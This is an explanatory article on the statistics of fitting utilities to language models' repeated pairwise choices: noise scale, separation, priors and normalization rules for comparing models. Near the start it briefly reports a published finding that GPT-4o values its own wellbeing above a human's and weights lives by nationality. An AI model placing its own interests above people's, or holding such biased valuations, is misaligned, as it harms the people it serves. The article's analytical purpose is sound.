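# Comparing fitted utilities across language models: the problem of scale

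## Background: how repeated choices become utility numbers

Researchers study a language model's preferences by repeatedly asking it to choose between pairs of outcomes. They then fit a number to each outcome, called its fitted utility, so that a simple statistical model reproduces the choices. They usually read the difference between two fitted utilities, the utility gap, as the strength of a preference. This works reasonably well within one language model, but comparing two is harder because the size of a gap depends on how consistently a language model answers as well as on what it prefers.

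Suppose two language models both prefer outcome X to outcome Y. Over many trials, Model 1 picks X 73% of the time and Model 2 picks X 98% of the time. Model 2 may prefer X more strongly, or its preference may be just as strong as Model 1's and its answers less random. In either case, a standard fit gives Model 2 a utility gap between X and Y about four times as large as Model 1's.

Published papers make claims about how strongly language models value things, and some rank the models. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted utilities to 23 models. Some of their conclusions were about a single model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they said would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life and values its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Other papers compare models. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster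 (2026) studied twelve models and found that the most risk-averse was nearly four times as averse to financial risk as the least. In *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, Yazan (2026) asked four models which of two qualities a future update should improve in them. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B chose honesty in 50% of the pairs that included it, while the model that favored honesty most chose it in 98%. To judge whether a spread like that reflects a difference in values, readers need to know how the researchers turned choices into numbers.

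### From prompts to choice frequencies

A forced-choice prompt gives a model two options and requires it to pick one. Mazeika and colleagues ask the model "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", list options A and B, and tell it to reply with the letter only. Each option is a short sentence describing an outcome, such as the model receiving a kayak, global poverty falling by 10%, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. The format doesn't allow "neither" or "about the same" as an answer, so a model with no preference still has to give a letter.

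A single answer shows which option a model prefers but not how strongly, so researchers repeat the question. Mazeika and colleagues sent each prompt ten times, swapped the order of the two options, and pooled the counts. Their 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about, so an algorithm chose which to query, favoring pairs whose outcomes had similar fitted utilities and few comparisons so far. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) cut the list to 50 outcomes and asked about all 1,225 pairs ten times in each order, for 24,500 answers per model for each version of the prompt. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) also covered every pair in both orders, and added four wordings of the question and random labels for the options.

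The result for each pair is a choice frequency, the share of trials in which the model picked X. With twenty answers per pair, this frequency can change only in steps of five percentage points, so the 98% in the opening example could not occur. The nearest possible values are 95% and 100%.

Swapping the order of the options is necessary because language models often favor an option for its position. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was labeled A. It chose $10,000 over the car in both orders, and the car over $1,000 in both. They interpret "always A" as the model's way of expressing indifference, and pooling the two orders turns it into a 50–50 split. In support, they show that utilities fitted to pooled answers predict unseen choices much better than utilities fitted to one order alone.

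The indifference reading is convincing for the car, but it is less obviously right in general, given how often the winner changes in some models. Yazan found that swapping the order changed the winner in 18.8% of decisive pairs for GPT-5.6-Terra, 19.8% for Gemma4-31B, 43.8% for Qwen3.8-27B and 46.2% for Claude-Sonnet-5. On many of those pairs, a model may well have a mild preference that the effect of position overrides. Yazan scores a pair as a tie when its two orders disagree, which moves every win rate toward 50%, especially for the models that flip most. This may explain some of Qwen's low score for honesty, but probably not all of it, since no moral quality reached Qwen's own top five and a uniform shift toward 50% would not change each model's ranking.

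### The random-utility model

To turn frequencies into utilities, researchers need an account of why the same model answers the same question differently. The usual account is a random-utility model. Each outcome has a fixed utility u, each trial adds a fresh random term to it, and the option with the higher total wins. The random term is the choice noise. Write it as s·ε, where ε is a random draw from a standard distribution and s, the noise scale, sets its size. The language model then picks X whenever

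u_X + s·ε_X > u_Y + s·ε_Y, or equivalently s·(ε_Y − ε_X) < u_X − u_Y.

So the probability of choosing X is the probability that the difference between two noise terms falls below the utility gap. What remains is to choose a distribution for the noise. Lurkin, in *Binary choice*, a set of lecture slides, uses the Gumbel distribution, which approximates the largest of many independent random quantities. The difference between two Gumbel draws follows a logistic distribution, and this gives the first of the two common formulas:

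P(X over Y) = Λ((u_X − u_Y)/s), where Λ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

With the noise scale s set to 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard tool for ranking things from pairwise contests. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* states explicitly that the scale is still part of the model when it is set to 1. As s grows without limit, both options become equally likely whatever their utilities, and as s shrinks to zero, the option with the higher utility is chosen every time.

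The second formula uses Gaussian noise and goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who proposed it in 1927. Each outcome has a mean utility μ and its own variance σ², and

P(X over Y) = Φ((μ_X − μ_Y)/√(σ_X² + σ_Y²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. The square root does the job of s, except that it can differ from pair to pair. Mazeika and colleagues use this form, and so do Trhlik and colleagues. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) applies it to 28 combinations of language model and outcome domain, and every fit predicted more than 85% of held-out choices. That is a useful check on the ordering. It says nothing about the unit, because a fit with every mean and every standard deviation multiplied by ten would make the same predictions.

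The opening example is easiest to work through in log-odds. If a model picks X with probability p, the log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)). They are zero at 50% and positive above it, and they grow without limit as p approaches 100%. Under the logistic formula, the log-odds equal (u_X − u_Y)/s, the utility gap in noise units.

Suppose both models have the same true gap of 1. Model 1 has a noise scale of 1, so it picks X with probability Λ(1), or 73%. Model 2 has a noise scale of 0.25, so it picks X with probability Λ(4), or 98%. A researcher who sees only these percentages and sets s = 1 for both models will estimate a gap of 1 for Model 1 and 4 for Model 2. A model with a true gap of 4 and a noise scale of 1 would also pick X 98% of the time, so the researcher cannot distinguish the two cases from choices alone.

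| Share of trials choosing X | Gap in noise units, logistic | Gap in noise units, Gaussian |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 73% | 1 | 0.62 |
| 88% | 2 | 1.18 |
| 95% | 3 | 1.67 |
| 98% | 4 | 2.10 |

Going from 95% to 98% adds about as much to the logistic gap as going from 73% to 88%, so small differences among very consistent answers have large effects on the fit. The formula also affects the comparison between models. For the same choices, Model 2's gap is 4 times Model 1's under the logistic formula and about 3.4 times under the Gaussian one.

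Such differences can be much larger than fourfold in real data. Buchanan and Foster had models choose between portfolios described by an expected return and a standard deviation. In their fits, one more percentage point of expected return, with the risk term fixed, raised the log-odds of choosing a portfolio by 1.48 in Gemma 4 (31B) and by 0.039 in Llama 3.1 (8B), a nearly fortyfold difference. Gemma may put more weight on returns, or its answers may be less noisy, but we can't tell which from the coefficient alone.

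### Where the noise comes from

Some of the noise in a language model's choices is deliberate. Before producing each token (a word or piece of a word), the model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible token. It divides the logits by a setting called the temperature, converts the results to probabilities, and draws one token at random according to those probabilities. Buchanan and Foster prove that this procedure is a random-utility model. It is equivalent to adding Gumbel noise to each logit, with the temperature as the noise scale, and choosing the token with the largest total. So when the answer is a single letter, the temperature directly scales the noise.

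It does not account for all of s, however. The proof concerns the tokens "A" and "B", whose logits already depend on how the researcher phrased and arranged the question. The formula also does not cover a whole answer when the model reasons first. Trhlik and colleagues allowed up to 768 tokens of reasoning before the letter, and each of those tokens is sampled randomly and can change the answer.

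For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Mazeika and colleagues found correlations above 0.99 between utilities fitted at different temperatures. This is good evidence that temperature does not change the relative spacing of outcomes. But doubling every utility in one list would leave the correlation the same, so it cannot show whether temperature changed the unit.

Changing the prompt can also make a model's choices vary. Trhlik and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B compare countries on traits such as beauty and democracy, and tested whether its choices changed with the prompt or the temperature. Paraphrases produced significant changes in 3 of 30 tests and temperature in 8 of 150, about what chance would produce at the usual 5% threshold. Changing the task around the question, for instance to writing a news article or a Reddit post, produced significant changes in 22 of 60. Such shifts are systematic,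 but they look like noise when the contexts are pooled. For example, a model that always picks X in news articles and never in Reddit posts picks it 50% of the time across an equal number of each.

Option order has a similar effect, and pooling the two orders shrinks the measured gap between options. Suppose a model's log-odds for X over Y would be 1 if position had no effect, and being listed first adds 3 to an option's log-odds. With X first, the log-odds are 4 and the model picks X 98% of the time. With Y first, they are −2 and it picks X 12% of the time. The pooled frequency is 55%, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.2, a fifth of the correct value. Buchanan and Foster avoid this by computing the log-odds separately for each order and averaging them, which here gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1. Their correction assumes that position adds the same amount in both orders. Studies that pool raw counts,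 as Mazeika and colleagues do, will tend to report smaller gaps for models that are sensitive to position.

All of these influences matter most when a model is nearly indifferent, because a small push can then change its answer. Buchanan and Foster included pairs in which both options were the same portfolio, so an unbiased model would split its answers evenly. Nine of the twelve models instead gave one label at least 95% of the probability on average. Repeating a prompt in one fixed order would make those models appear to strongly prefer one of two identical options. When a model does strongly prefer one option, the same influences are still present but hard to see, because a drop in log-odds from 8 to 5 only lowers the choice probability from 99.97% to 99.3%.

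Models can also be inconsistent in ways that no noise scale can describe. Chawla and colleagues tested seven open-weight models on four tasks, one of which asked whom a runaway car should kill. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b tended to choose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. Independent noise around a single ranking can produce such a cycle by chance in a small sample, but the inconsistencies were too large to be explained this way in nearly every combination of model and task, and they persisted even when the wording and order were fixed. The Gaussian formula is somewhat more flexible because its variances differ between outcomes, but it also rules out a cycle in the underlying majority choices.

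Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model has several internally consistent rankings and uses one of them to answer each trial. On the car dilemmas, they found the equivalent of about five rankings in DeepSeek-R1 14B and one in Gemma 4 31B. A small gap between two of DeepSeek's fitted utilities may therefore be an average of strong preferences in opposite directions.

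## What pairwise choices determine and what they leave free

Even if the random-utility model is exactly right and researchers can ask as many questions as they like, they can't recover the utilities completely, because many sets of utilities predict the same choices.

### Changing the numbers without changing the choices

Take any set of utilities with noise scale s. Pick a positive number c and any number d, then replace every utility u with cu + d and the noise scale s with cs. Under the logistic formula, the probability of choosing X over Y depends only on the utility gap divided by the noise scale, and

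((cu_X + d) − (cu_Y + d))/(cs) = c(u_X − u_Y)/(cs) = (u_X − u_Y)/s.

The constant d cancels in the subtraction and c cancels in the division, so every choice probability stays the same. In the Gaussian form each outcome has its own standard deviation, so the replacement is cμ + d for every mean μ and cσ for every σ. Then

((cμ_X + d) − (cμ_Y + d))/√(c²σ_X² + c²σ_Y²) = (μ_X − μ_Y)/√(σ_X² + σ_Y²),

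and again nothing changes.

A fitting program searches for the utilities with the highest likelihood, which is the probability that the statistical model assigns to the observed answers. The likelihood is a product of choice probabilities, so the old and new numbers have the same likelihood for every possible set of answers, and collecting more answers doesn't help distinguish between them.

Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, write the interchangeable solutions as an equivalence class, {(cw, cσ) : c > 0}, where w is the utility parameters and σ is the noise scale. (BTL stands for Bradley–Terry–Luce, another name for the Bradley–Terry model.) Every member of the class predicts the same answers, so Li and Xu fix σ in advance and estimate only w. For rankings, they separately remove the constant d by requiring the utilities to sum to zero.

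An analyst can estimate the noise scale instead, but only after fixing the unit another way. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, sets the utility of the worst consequence to 0 and the best to 1, then estimates how sharply GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet respond to differences in expected utility. This sensitivity plays the role of 1/s. As Li and Xu point out, a noise scale estimated this way is meaningful only relative to the chosen range of utilities. The same trade-off appears at the level of tokens. One of Buchanan and Foster's measures is the probability that a model answers with one of the offered labels. It depends on the temperature τ only through the ratio κ/τ, so doubling both κ and τ leaves it unchanged.

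Setting s = 1 is harmless within a single fit, and statisticians rarely discuss it at length. *Moment estimation in paired comparison models with a growing number of subjects* (2025) covers it in one sentence. With two language models, the choice matters because each fit then measures utility in units of that model's own noise.

With the logistic formula, only c and d are left free. The choice probabilities determine every utility gap in noise units, so two solutions that agree on all the probabilities can differ only in their zero and unit. The Gaussian form with free variances can leave more undetermined when there are few outcomes. Three outcomes have three means and three standard deviations. Fixing the zero and the unit leaves four free numbers, but there are only three choice probabilities to fit. Studies with dozens or hundreds of outcomes don't have this problem because they have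 far more probabilities than parameters.

### Which quantities survive

Suppose a logistic fit gives a kayak a utility of 1, a car 2 and a house 4, with a noise scale of 1. Multiplying each utility by 3 and then subtracting 5 gives −2, 1 and 7. If the noise scale is also multiplied by 3, the model still picks the car over the kayak 73% of the time and the house over the car 88% of the time.

| Quantity | First version | Second version | Do the choices determine it? |
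| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order | house, car, kayak | house, car, kayak | yes |
| Utility of the house | 4 | 7 | no |
| Gap between house and car | 2 | 6 | no |
| House's utility divided by the car's | 2 | 7 | no |
| House–car gap divided by car–kayak gap | 2 | 2 | yes |
| House–car gap in noise units | 2 | 2 | yes |

Changing the zero or unit of a model's utility scale also preserves points of indifference, since equal utilities stay equal. If GPT-4o really is indifferent between $3,000 and a car, the two have equal utility on every such scale. The correlation between two models' utilities doesn't depend on the zero or unit of either scale, so it stays the same too.

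The ratio of two raw utilities doesn't depend on the unit, but it changes if the zero moves. The claim "this model values a house twice as much as a car" is therefore meaningless unless something other than the choices defines the zero. The choices do determine the gap between two utilities in noise units, but that gap depends on both the strength of the preference and the amount of noise. Dividing one gap by another within the same model cancels the noise scale, which makes ratios of gaps more useful for comparing models.

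Fixing the zero doesn't affect the gap between any two utilities, so researchers can do it however they like. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* centers each set of utilities on an average of zero. Another common rule is to set the utility of one outcome, the anchor, to zero. The error bar on a single utility depends partly on which rule is used. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, prove that making the utilities sum to zero gives the smallest total variance across the fitted values. They also show that a poorly chosen anchor adds its own uncertainty to the utilities of all the other outcomes.

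Ratios of utility gaps depend on assumptions about the noise in choices. Mazeika and colleagues note that preferences alone determine a utility function only up to monotonic transformations, so any relabeling that keeps the order is equally good. Information about the size of the gaps comes from choice frequencies, and an analyst needs a formula to convert a frequency into a gap. The ratios therefore differ somewhat between the logistic and Gaussian formulas.

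Both formulas also assume that no pair is inherently easier to compare than another. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), a paper on models of random choice, separates the utility gap from comparison difficulty, which can depend on any feature of the two options. Suppose a language model picks $1,010 over $1,000 in 98% of trials, because the comparison is trivial, but picks each of them over a kayak half the time. Fitting the first result requires a gap of 4 noise units between the two sums, but fitting the second requires the sums to have equal utility, so no single set of utilities with one noise scale fits both.

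Some LLM studies include many such easy pairs. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* checked whether saving more members of the same religion, species or country received a higher fitted utility. The rank correlation between the number saved and the utility averaged 0.9998 across 21 combinations of language model and domain. This is strong evidence that the fits recover the order. The size of the utility gap between "save 10" and "save 20" is harder to interpret, since it may partly reflect how easy the two numbers are to compare.

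### How the fit records consistency

Whether a consistent model gets larger utility gaps depends on what the analyst holds fixed. Two models might have the same true utilities of −1, 0 and 1 for three outcomes but differ in noise, with a standard deviation on each outcome of 1 for Model 1 and 0.25 for Model 2. Under the Gaussian formula, Model 1 picks the middle outcome over the worst in 76% of trials and Model 2 in 99.8%. Analysts commonly fit such models in one of two ways.

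| Convention | Model 1 | Model 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise fixed at σ = 1 | means −1, 0, 1 | means −4, 0, 4 |
| Means standardized, σ free | means −1, 0, 1; σ = 1 | means −1, 0, 1; σ = 0.25 |

Standardizing the fitted means shifts and rescales them to have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. Differences in consistency between models then appear in σ instead of in the means. The inflated gaps between means appear only when the analyst fixes the unit of noise.

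Work on language models uses both conventions. *Extracting utility functions from LLMs*, a blog post that implements the method of Mazeika and colleagues, standardizes the means and rescales the variances to match. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) sets σ to 1 for each of 500 items and fits the means to 12,500 comparisons, so a more consistent model gets more widely spaced means. This is not a problem for the study, which uses the fit to score decisiveness from 0 (an ambivalent model) to 1 (a model that always chooses its higher-ranked item), but it would mislead a reader who took the means as strengths of preference.

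Readers therefore can't interpret the utility gaps in a paper that reports only the Thurstone formula with free variances. They also need to know how the code fixed the unit. Standardizing is itself a convention, and it assumes that every model's utilities have the same spread. The next section compares it with the alternatives.

### Answers that never vary

So far the models' answers have varied at least a little. But many language models give the same answer every time on many pairs, which changes how the fit behaves. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) asked a model about all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios, ten times each. Suppose one of those pairs comes out 10 to 0.

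If g is the gap in noise units, the likelihood of ten choices out of ten under the logistic formula is Λ(g)^10. This is 28% for a gap of 2, 83% for a gap of 4, 98% for a gap of 6 and 99.95% for a gap of 10. The likelihood keeps rising as the gap grows, so no finite gap is the best fit, a problem called separation. The answers are good evidence against a small gap, but we can't use them to tell a large gap from an enormous one. For a pair that comes out 7 to 3, the likelihood peaks at a finite gap of ln(7/3), or 0.85.

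With many outcomes, a finite fit can exist despite a unanimous pair, because other comparisons can keep the difference between the two utilities finite. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) gives the exact condition, which L. R. Ford Jr. published in 1957. A finite fit exists if and only if the outcomes can't be split into two groups, A and B, such that every choice between a member of A and a member of B went to the member of A. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) also credits Ernst Zermelo for work on the problem in 1929, and points out that linking all the outcomes through comparisons isn't enough to guarantee a finite fit.

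Wu and colleagues describe Ford's condition using arrows between outcomes, where an arrow runs from X to Y if the model chose X over Y at least once. The condition holds when you can get from any outcome to any other by following arrows.

To see why the condition is necessary, suppose that group A won every comparison with group B. Adding the same amount t to every utility in A leaves the gaps within each group unchanged but increases every gap between the groups by t, which makes the observed answers more probable. The likelihood therefore keeps rising as t increases.

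The condition is also sufficient. Suppose the arrows lead, directly or through other outcomes, from every outcome to every other, and the gap between two utilities grows without limit. Then the path from the lower outcome to the higher one includes a step where the model chose an outcome whose utility falls without limit relative to that of the outcome it rejected. The probability of that answer goes to zero, and so does the likelihood, so the best fit must have finite gaps. *ChoiceRank* (2016) proves a more general version and shows that the best fit is unique.

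A perfectly ordered set of answers fails the test. If the model always picks the higher-ranked outcome, and A contains the top outcome while B contains the rest, A wins every time. The same happens wherever we cut the ranking, so none of the gaps between utilities has a finite best-fitting value. Butler and Whelan call this complete separation and note that only the order of the utilities then matters.

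Partial separation is probably more common. A model might choose inconsistently among small gifts and among natural disasters but always choose a gift over a disaster. The gaps within each group are then finite, but the gap between the groups is unbounded. Butler and Whelan give an algorithm that finds such groups, sets aside the comparisons with fitted probabilities of 0 or 1, and fits the rest in the usual way.

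When the choices are close to separation, a single answer can determine whether the fitted gaps are finite. Suppose a model compares X, Y and Z ten times per pair and always follows the order X, Y, Z, except that it picks Z over X once. That answer creates an arrow from the bottom of the ranking to the top, so Ford's condition holds. The best-fitting gaps between X and Y and between Y and Z are both 2.31. Without that answer, both would be infinite. If the model picks Z over X twice, both gaps fall to 1.63.

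More repetitions make separation less likely, but the number required can be very large. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley--Terry model* (2026) shows that, with n outcomes and L comparisons per pair, the chance that at least one pair is unanimous is at most n(n − 1)(κ/(1 + κ))^L, where κ is e raised to the range of the utilities in noise units. For 50 outcomes spanning 2 noise units, about 86 comparisons per pair bring the bound below 5%. For a span of 4 units, it takes about 600. Trhlik and colleagues used 20. The bound is conservative, because Ford's condition can hold even when many pairs are unanimous. But it shows that the problem is worst for the most consistent models, whose gaps also look largest.

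Estimated position effects can also be infinite. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) studies contests with a home advantage, which corresponds to being listed first in a prompt. If one group was at home in every match against another group and won them all, the likelihood peaks at an infinite home advantage. If a language model always answers "A", a separate position term can therefore account for every answer, whatever the utilities are.

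### Consistent answers that follow no order

Ford's condition depends on how answers to different pairs combine, so a model that always gives the same answer to each pair can still satisfy it. Suppose a model picks X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, ten times out of ten in each case. These choices form a loop, so a finite fit exists, and by symmetry it gives all three outcomes the same utility. The fit therefore predicts a 50–50 split on each pair. Since the model's answers to each pair never varied, the fitted noise here reflects a failure of transitivity.

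When researchers ask about each pair only once, they can't separate these two sources of noise. *Extracting utility functions from LLMs* collected one answer from Llama 3.2 on each of 15,912 pairs of lotteries and coded it as 0 or 1. The fitted utilities predicted about 72% of the answers used to fit them. The other 28% could be random or stable answers that fit no single ranking. Li and Xu warn that without repeated questions, choice frequencies don't reliably estimate the choice probabilities.

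### Where a finite gap comes from

Software usually reports a finite gap even for separated data. That number comes largely from a decision by the analyst.

The simplest fix adds half a choice to each option's count. If a language model picks the same option 10 times out of 10, the counts become 10.5 and 0.5, and the log-odds gap is ln(10.5/0.5) = ln 21 = 3.04. For 100 out of 100, the gap is ln(100.5/0.5) = ln 201 = 5.30. If two models always pick the same option, one can therefore get a gap 74% larger than the other's only because one researcher asked each question 10 times and another asked it 100 times. The size of the addition affects the gap just as much.

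| Added to each side | 10 of 10 | 20 of 20 | 100 of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.40 | 3.04 | 4.62 |
| 0.5 | 3.04 | 3.71 | 5.30 |
| 0.1 | 4.62 | 5.30 | 6.91 |

There are good statistical reasons to use the half-choice rule. Li and Xu discuss Firth's correction, a penalty that reduces the bias of the fitted values and always gives a finite answer when the design itself can identify the parameters. For a single pair, it multiplies the likelihood by the square root of p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing X. This turns p^10 into p^10.5 · (1 − p)^0.5, which is the likelihood under the half-choice rule. The resulting value of 3.04 still doesn't measure how strongly the model prefers X.

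Priors work in a similar way. A prior is a probability distribution that describes which gaps are plausible before any answers come in. The table shows the most probable gap given the answers and a bell-shaped prior centered on zero, for three widths of the prior.

| Standard deviation of the prior | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.58 | 1.63 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 3.28 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 5.25 |
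| No prior | 0.85 | no finite value |

Widening the prior from 3 to 10 barely changes the gap for the model that wavers but raises it by 60% for the model that doesn't. A ridge penalty, which subtracts a multiple of the squared gap from the log-likelihood, gives the same results as this kind of prior. Helzner notes that if a model picks the best option in every problem, the likelihood keeps rising as sensitivity increases, and only the prior keeps the sensitivity estimate finite. Li and Xu say more generally that when answers are separated, the size of the estimate in the unbounded direction depends mainly on the strength of the penalty.

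Stopping the fitting program early has the same effect and is easier to overlook. These programs usually start with all utilities near zero and improve them in small steps. When one option is chosen ten times out of ten, every step widens the gap between the two utilities, but by less each time. Plain gradient ascent on the average log-likelihood, with a step size of 0.1, reaches a gap of about 2.2 after 100 steps, 4.6 after 1,000 and 6.9 after 10,000. Butler and Whelan observe that when such a program reaches its iteration limit, it is usually because some of the estimates don't exist. The code in *Extracting utility functions from LLMs* always runs for a set number of steps, 1,000 in its main example, so a user would get no such warning. It also adds a small constant to the variances. The answers in that example were too disorderly for these settings to matter much, but they would affect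 the result if the answers were perfectly ordered.

Standardizing the means doesn't solve the problem. When a model's answers are perfectly ordered, the standard deviations shrink toward zero instead of the means growing, and any standardized means in the right order can fit equally well. The ratios of the gaps between means are then arbitrary too, although they are well defined for a model whose answers to the same comparison vary.

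### An order without intensities

A fully deterministic model is the limiting case in which the noise scale is zero. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) notes that when a choice probability is 0 or 1, a utility function with no noise explains the choice, and repeating the question produces the same response. Such a model picks X over Y whenever u_X > u_Y, whatever the size of the difference, so utilities of 0, 1 and 2 lead to the same answers as utilities of 0, 1 and 1,000. Choices made with some noise leave only c and d free, but choices made without noise fit any transformation of the utilities that preserves their order and exact ties, so they don't determine the ratios of gaps.

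Some models look deterministic only because researchers count sampled answers. A model that gives X a probability of 99.99% will almost always answer X ten times out of ten, but its log-odds are finite, at about 9.2. Researchers with access to next-token probabilities can calculate the log-odds directly, as Buchanan and Foster do and as *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* does. This avoids separation, but the result is still a utility difference measured in units of noise. The method is also harder to apply to models that reason before they answer.

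Different questions can also reveal more about a deterministic model. Suppose it ranks X above Y and Y above Z. Researchers can offer it Y for certain against a lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise, and raise p until its answer switches. If the model values a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes, an assumption that Mazeika and colleagues call the expected utility property, then at the switching point

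(u_Y − u_Z)/(u_X − u_Z) = p.

If the assumption holds for the model, this recovers a ratio of utility gaps without using any noise. The zero and the unit of the scale are still free.

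## Ways to put two models' utilities on one scale

To compare two language models' utilities, researchers must set a zero and a unit for each model. Several rules do this, and they can give opposite answers about the same choices.

### Four outcomes under six rules

Suppose two models compare four outcomes: a museum burns down, nothing changes, the model receives $10,000, and a city gains a park. Logistic fits with s = 1 give these utilities.

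| | Museum fire | No change | $10,000 | Park |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 1.8 | 2 |
| Model 2 | −1.5 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Both models rank the outcomes in the same order. Model 1 picks the park over no change in 88% of trials and Model 2 in 98%. We want to know which model values the park more, meaning which has the larger utility gap between the park and no change.

In the formulas below, u is the utility of any outcome, u₀ is the utility of no change, and the other subscripts name an outcome.

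| Rule | Rescaled utility | What the rule makes equal in both models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise units | u/s | the noise scale |
| One anchor | u − u₀ | the utility of no change |
| Two anchors | (u − u₀)/(u₀ − u_fire) | the gap between no change and the fire |
| Range 0 to 1 | (u − u_worst)/(u_best − u_worst) | the gap between the best and worst outcomes |
| Standardizing | (u − mean)/(standard deviation) | the average and the spread |
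| Money | (u − u₀)/(u_$10,000 − u₀) | the value of gaining $10,000 |

Applying each rule to the example gives the following values, with Model 1 before the slash and Model 2 after it.

| Rule | Museum fire | No change | $10,000 | Park | Park minus no change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise units, or one anchor with s = 1 | −0.50 / −1.50 | 0 / 0 | 1.80 / 1.00 | 2.00 / 4.00 | 2.00 / **4.00** |
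| Two anchors | −1 / −1 | 0 / 0 | 3.60 / 0.67 | 4.00 / 2.67 | **4.00** / 2.67 |
| Range 0 to 1 | 0 / 0 | 0.20 / 0.27 | 0.92 / 0.45 | 1 / 1 | **0.80** / 0.73 |
| Standardizing | −1.21 / −1.18 | −0.76 / −0.43 | 0.89 / 0.06 | 1.08 / 1.55 | 1.83 / **1.99** |
| Money | −0.28 / −1.50 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 1.11 / 4.00 | 1.11 / **4.00** |

Model 2 values the park more when utilities are expressed in noise units, standardized, or converted to money, but Model 1 values it more when they are scaled by two anchors or to a range of 0 to 1. Every row predicts the same choices, so asking the models more questions would not show which one values the park more.

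A narrower claim does hold in every row, which is that Model 2 values the park more relative to $10,000 than Model 1 does. The utility gap between the park and no change is 1.11 times the gap between $10,000 and no change for Model 1, and 4 times for Model 2. These ratios don't depend on the choice of zero or unit.

Halving Model 2's noise scale would double its gap in noise units. It would not change the values obtained by fixing two anchors, rescaling to a 0-to-1 range, standardizing, or converting to money. These four rules remove the effect of consistency if the random-utility model is right, but they still disagree because each assumes that something different is equal in the two models.

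### Anchors

A single anchor fixes the zero but not the unit. Tripling Model 1's utilities and noise scale keeps "no change" at 0 but moves the park from 2 to 6, above Model 2's value of 4. With "no change" as the anchor, a reader can still tell whether an outcome is better or worse than the status quo, but not how much better unless the analyst has also fixed the unit. A study of deployment contexts, discussed later, also uses this anchor.

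A second anchor fixes the unit, but the rescaled utilities then depend on the gap between the two anchors. In the example, this gap is small for Model 1, which picks no change over the museum fire only 62% of the time. If that figure were 60%, the gap would fall from 0.5 to 0.41 and the park's rescaled utility would rise from 4 to 4.9. The anchors should therefore be far enough apart to measure the gap well, but not so far apart that a model's answers never vary. Both models must also rank the anchors the same way. If one model preferred the fire to no change, the denominator would be negative and the rule would reverse that model's ranking.

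### Range and standard deviation

The range rule is a two-anchor rule in which the anchors are each model's own highest-utility and lowest-utility outcomes. The park is the best outcome for both models here, so its value is 1 for both, and only its distance from other outcomes can differ.

The extremes determine all the values in between. If we add a fifth outcome, an asteroid striking the Earth, with a utility of −4 for Model 1 and −6 for Model 2, the gap between the park and no change falls to 0.33 for Model 1 and 0.40 for Model 2. Model 2 now values the park more than Model 1 does. Extreme outcomes are also the hardest to measure. With these utilities, there is a 95% chance that Model 2 would never pick the asteroid over no change in 20 trials. If it never picked the asteroid over anything, the asteroid's utility would have no finite best fit, and a prior or a stopping rule would set the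 unit for every other outcome.

Helzner, whose fits use this range, cites Wilcox's warning that sensitivity (1/s) isn't comparable across contexts unless analysts normalize the utility scale for each context. Helzner's rule meets this condition only because all the problems in one of his experiments draw on the same set of consequences, so he compares sensitivities only within an experiment. In the example, adding an outcome changes the comparison. On a 0-to-1 scale, sensitivity equals the range in noise units, which is 2.5 for Model 1 and 5.5 for Model 2. Adding the asteroid raises these to 6 and 10, which lowers the ratio of Model 2's sensitivity to Model 1's from 2.2 to 1.7.

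Standardizing uses all the outcomes, so a single extreme one has less influence. But it makes the result depend on how many outcomes of each kind are on the list. Suppose the researchers add parks in two more cities, and each model gives them the same utility as the first park. The standardized gap between a park and no change rises from 1.83 to 1.91 for Model 1 and falls from 1.99 to 1.81 for Model 2. Model 1 now has the larger gap, although neither model's unstandardized utilities for the original outcomes have changed.

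This matters for any study with a long list of outcomes, because there is no natural mix of outcomes to include. A researcher who writes forty outcomes about money and five about animals has partly decided how large the gaps on the animal outcomes will look. Comparing standardized values requires, at a minimum, that the models faced the same list. Standardizing also hides some of the uncertainty in the fit (discussed in the section on confidence intervals).

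### Money and other common goods

Money may be a more natural unit, since people often compare values in dollars, but the resulting ratios also depend on each model's utility for money. In the example, the park has 1.11 times the utility of $10,000 for Model 1 and 4 times for Model 2. Model 2's ratio could be higher because it places more value on the park or less on money. If its utility for $10,000 fell from 1 to 0.1 and its utility for the park stayed the same, the ratio would rise from 4 to 40.

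The same problem arises with people. *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2018) starts from the common intuition that a rich person can give up $100 more easily than a poor one. If so, $100 is not the same amount of utility for both. It is even less clear what receiving $10,000 means to a language model, which has no bank account. One model might read the outcome as money for its developer, and another as money to give away.

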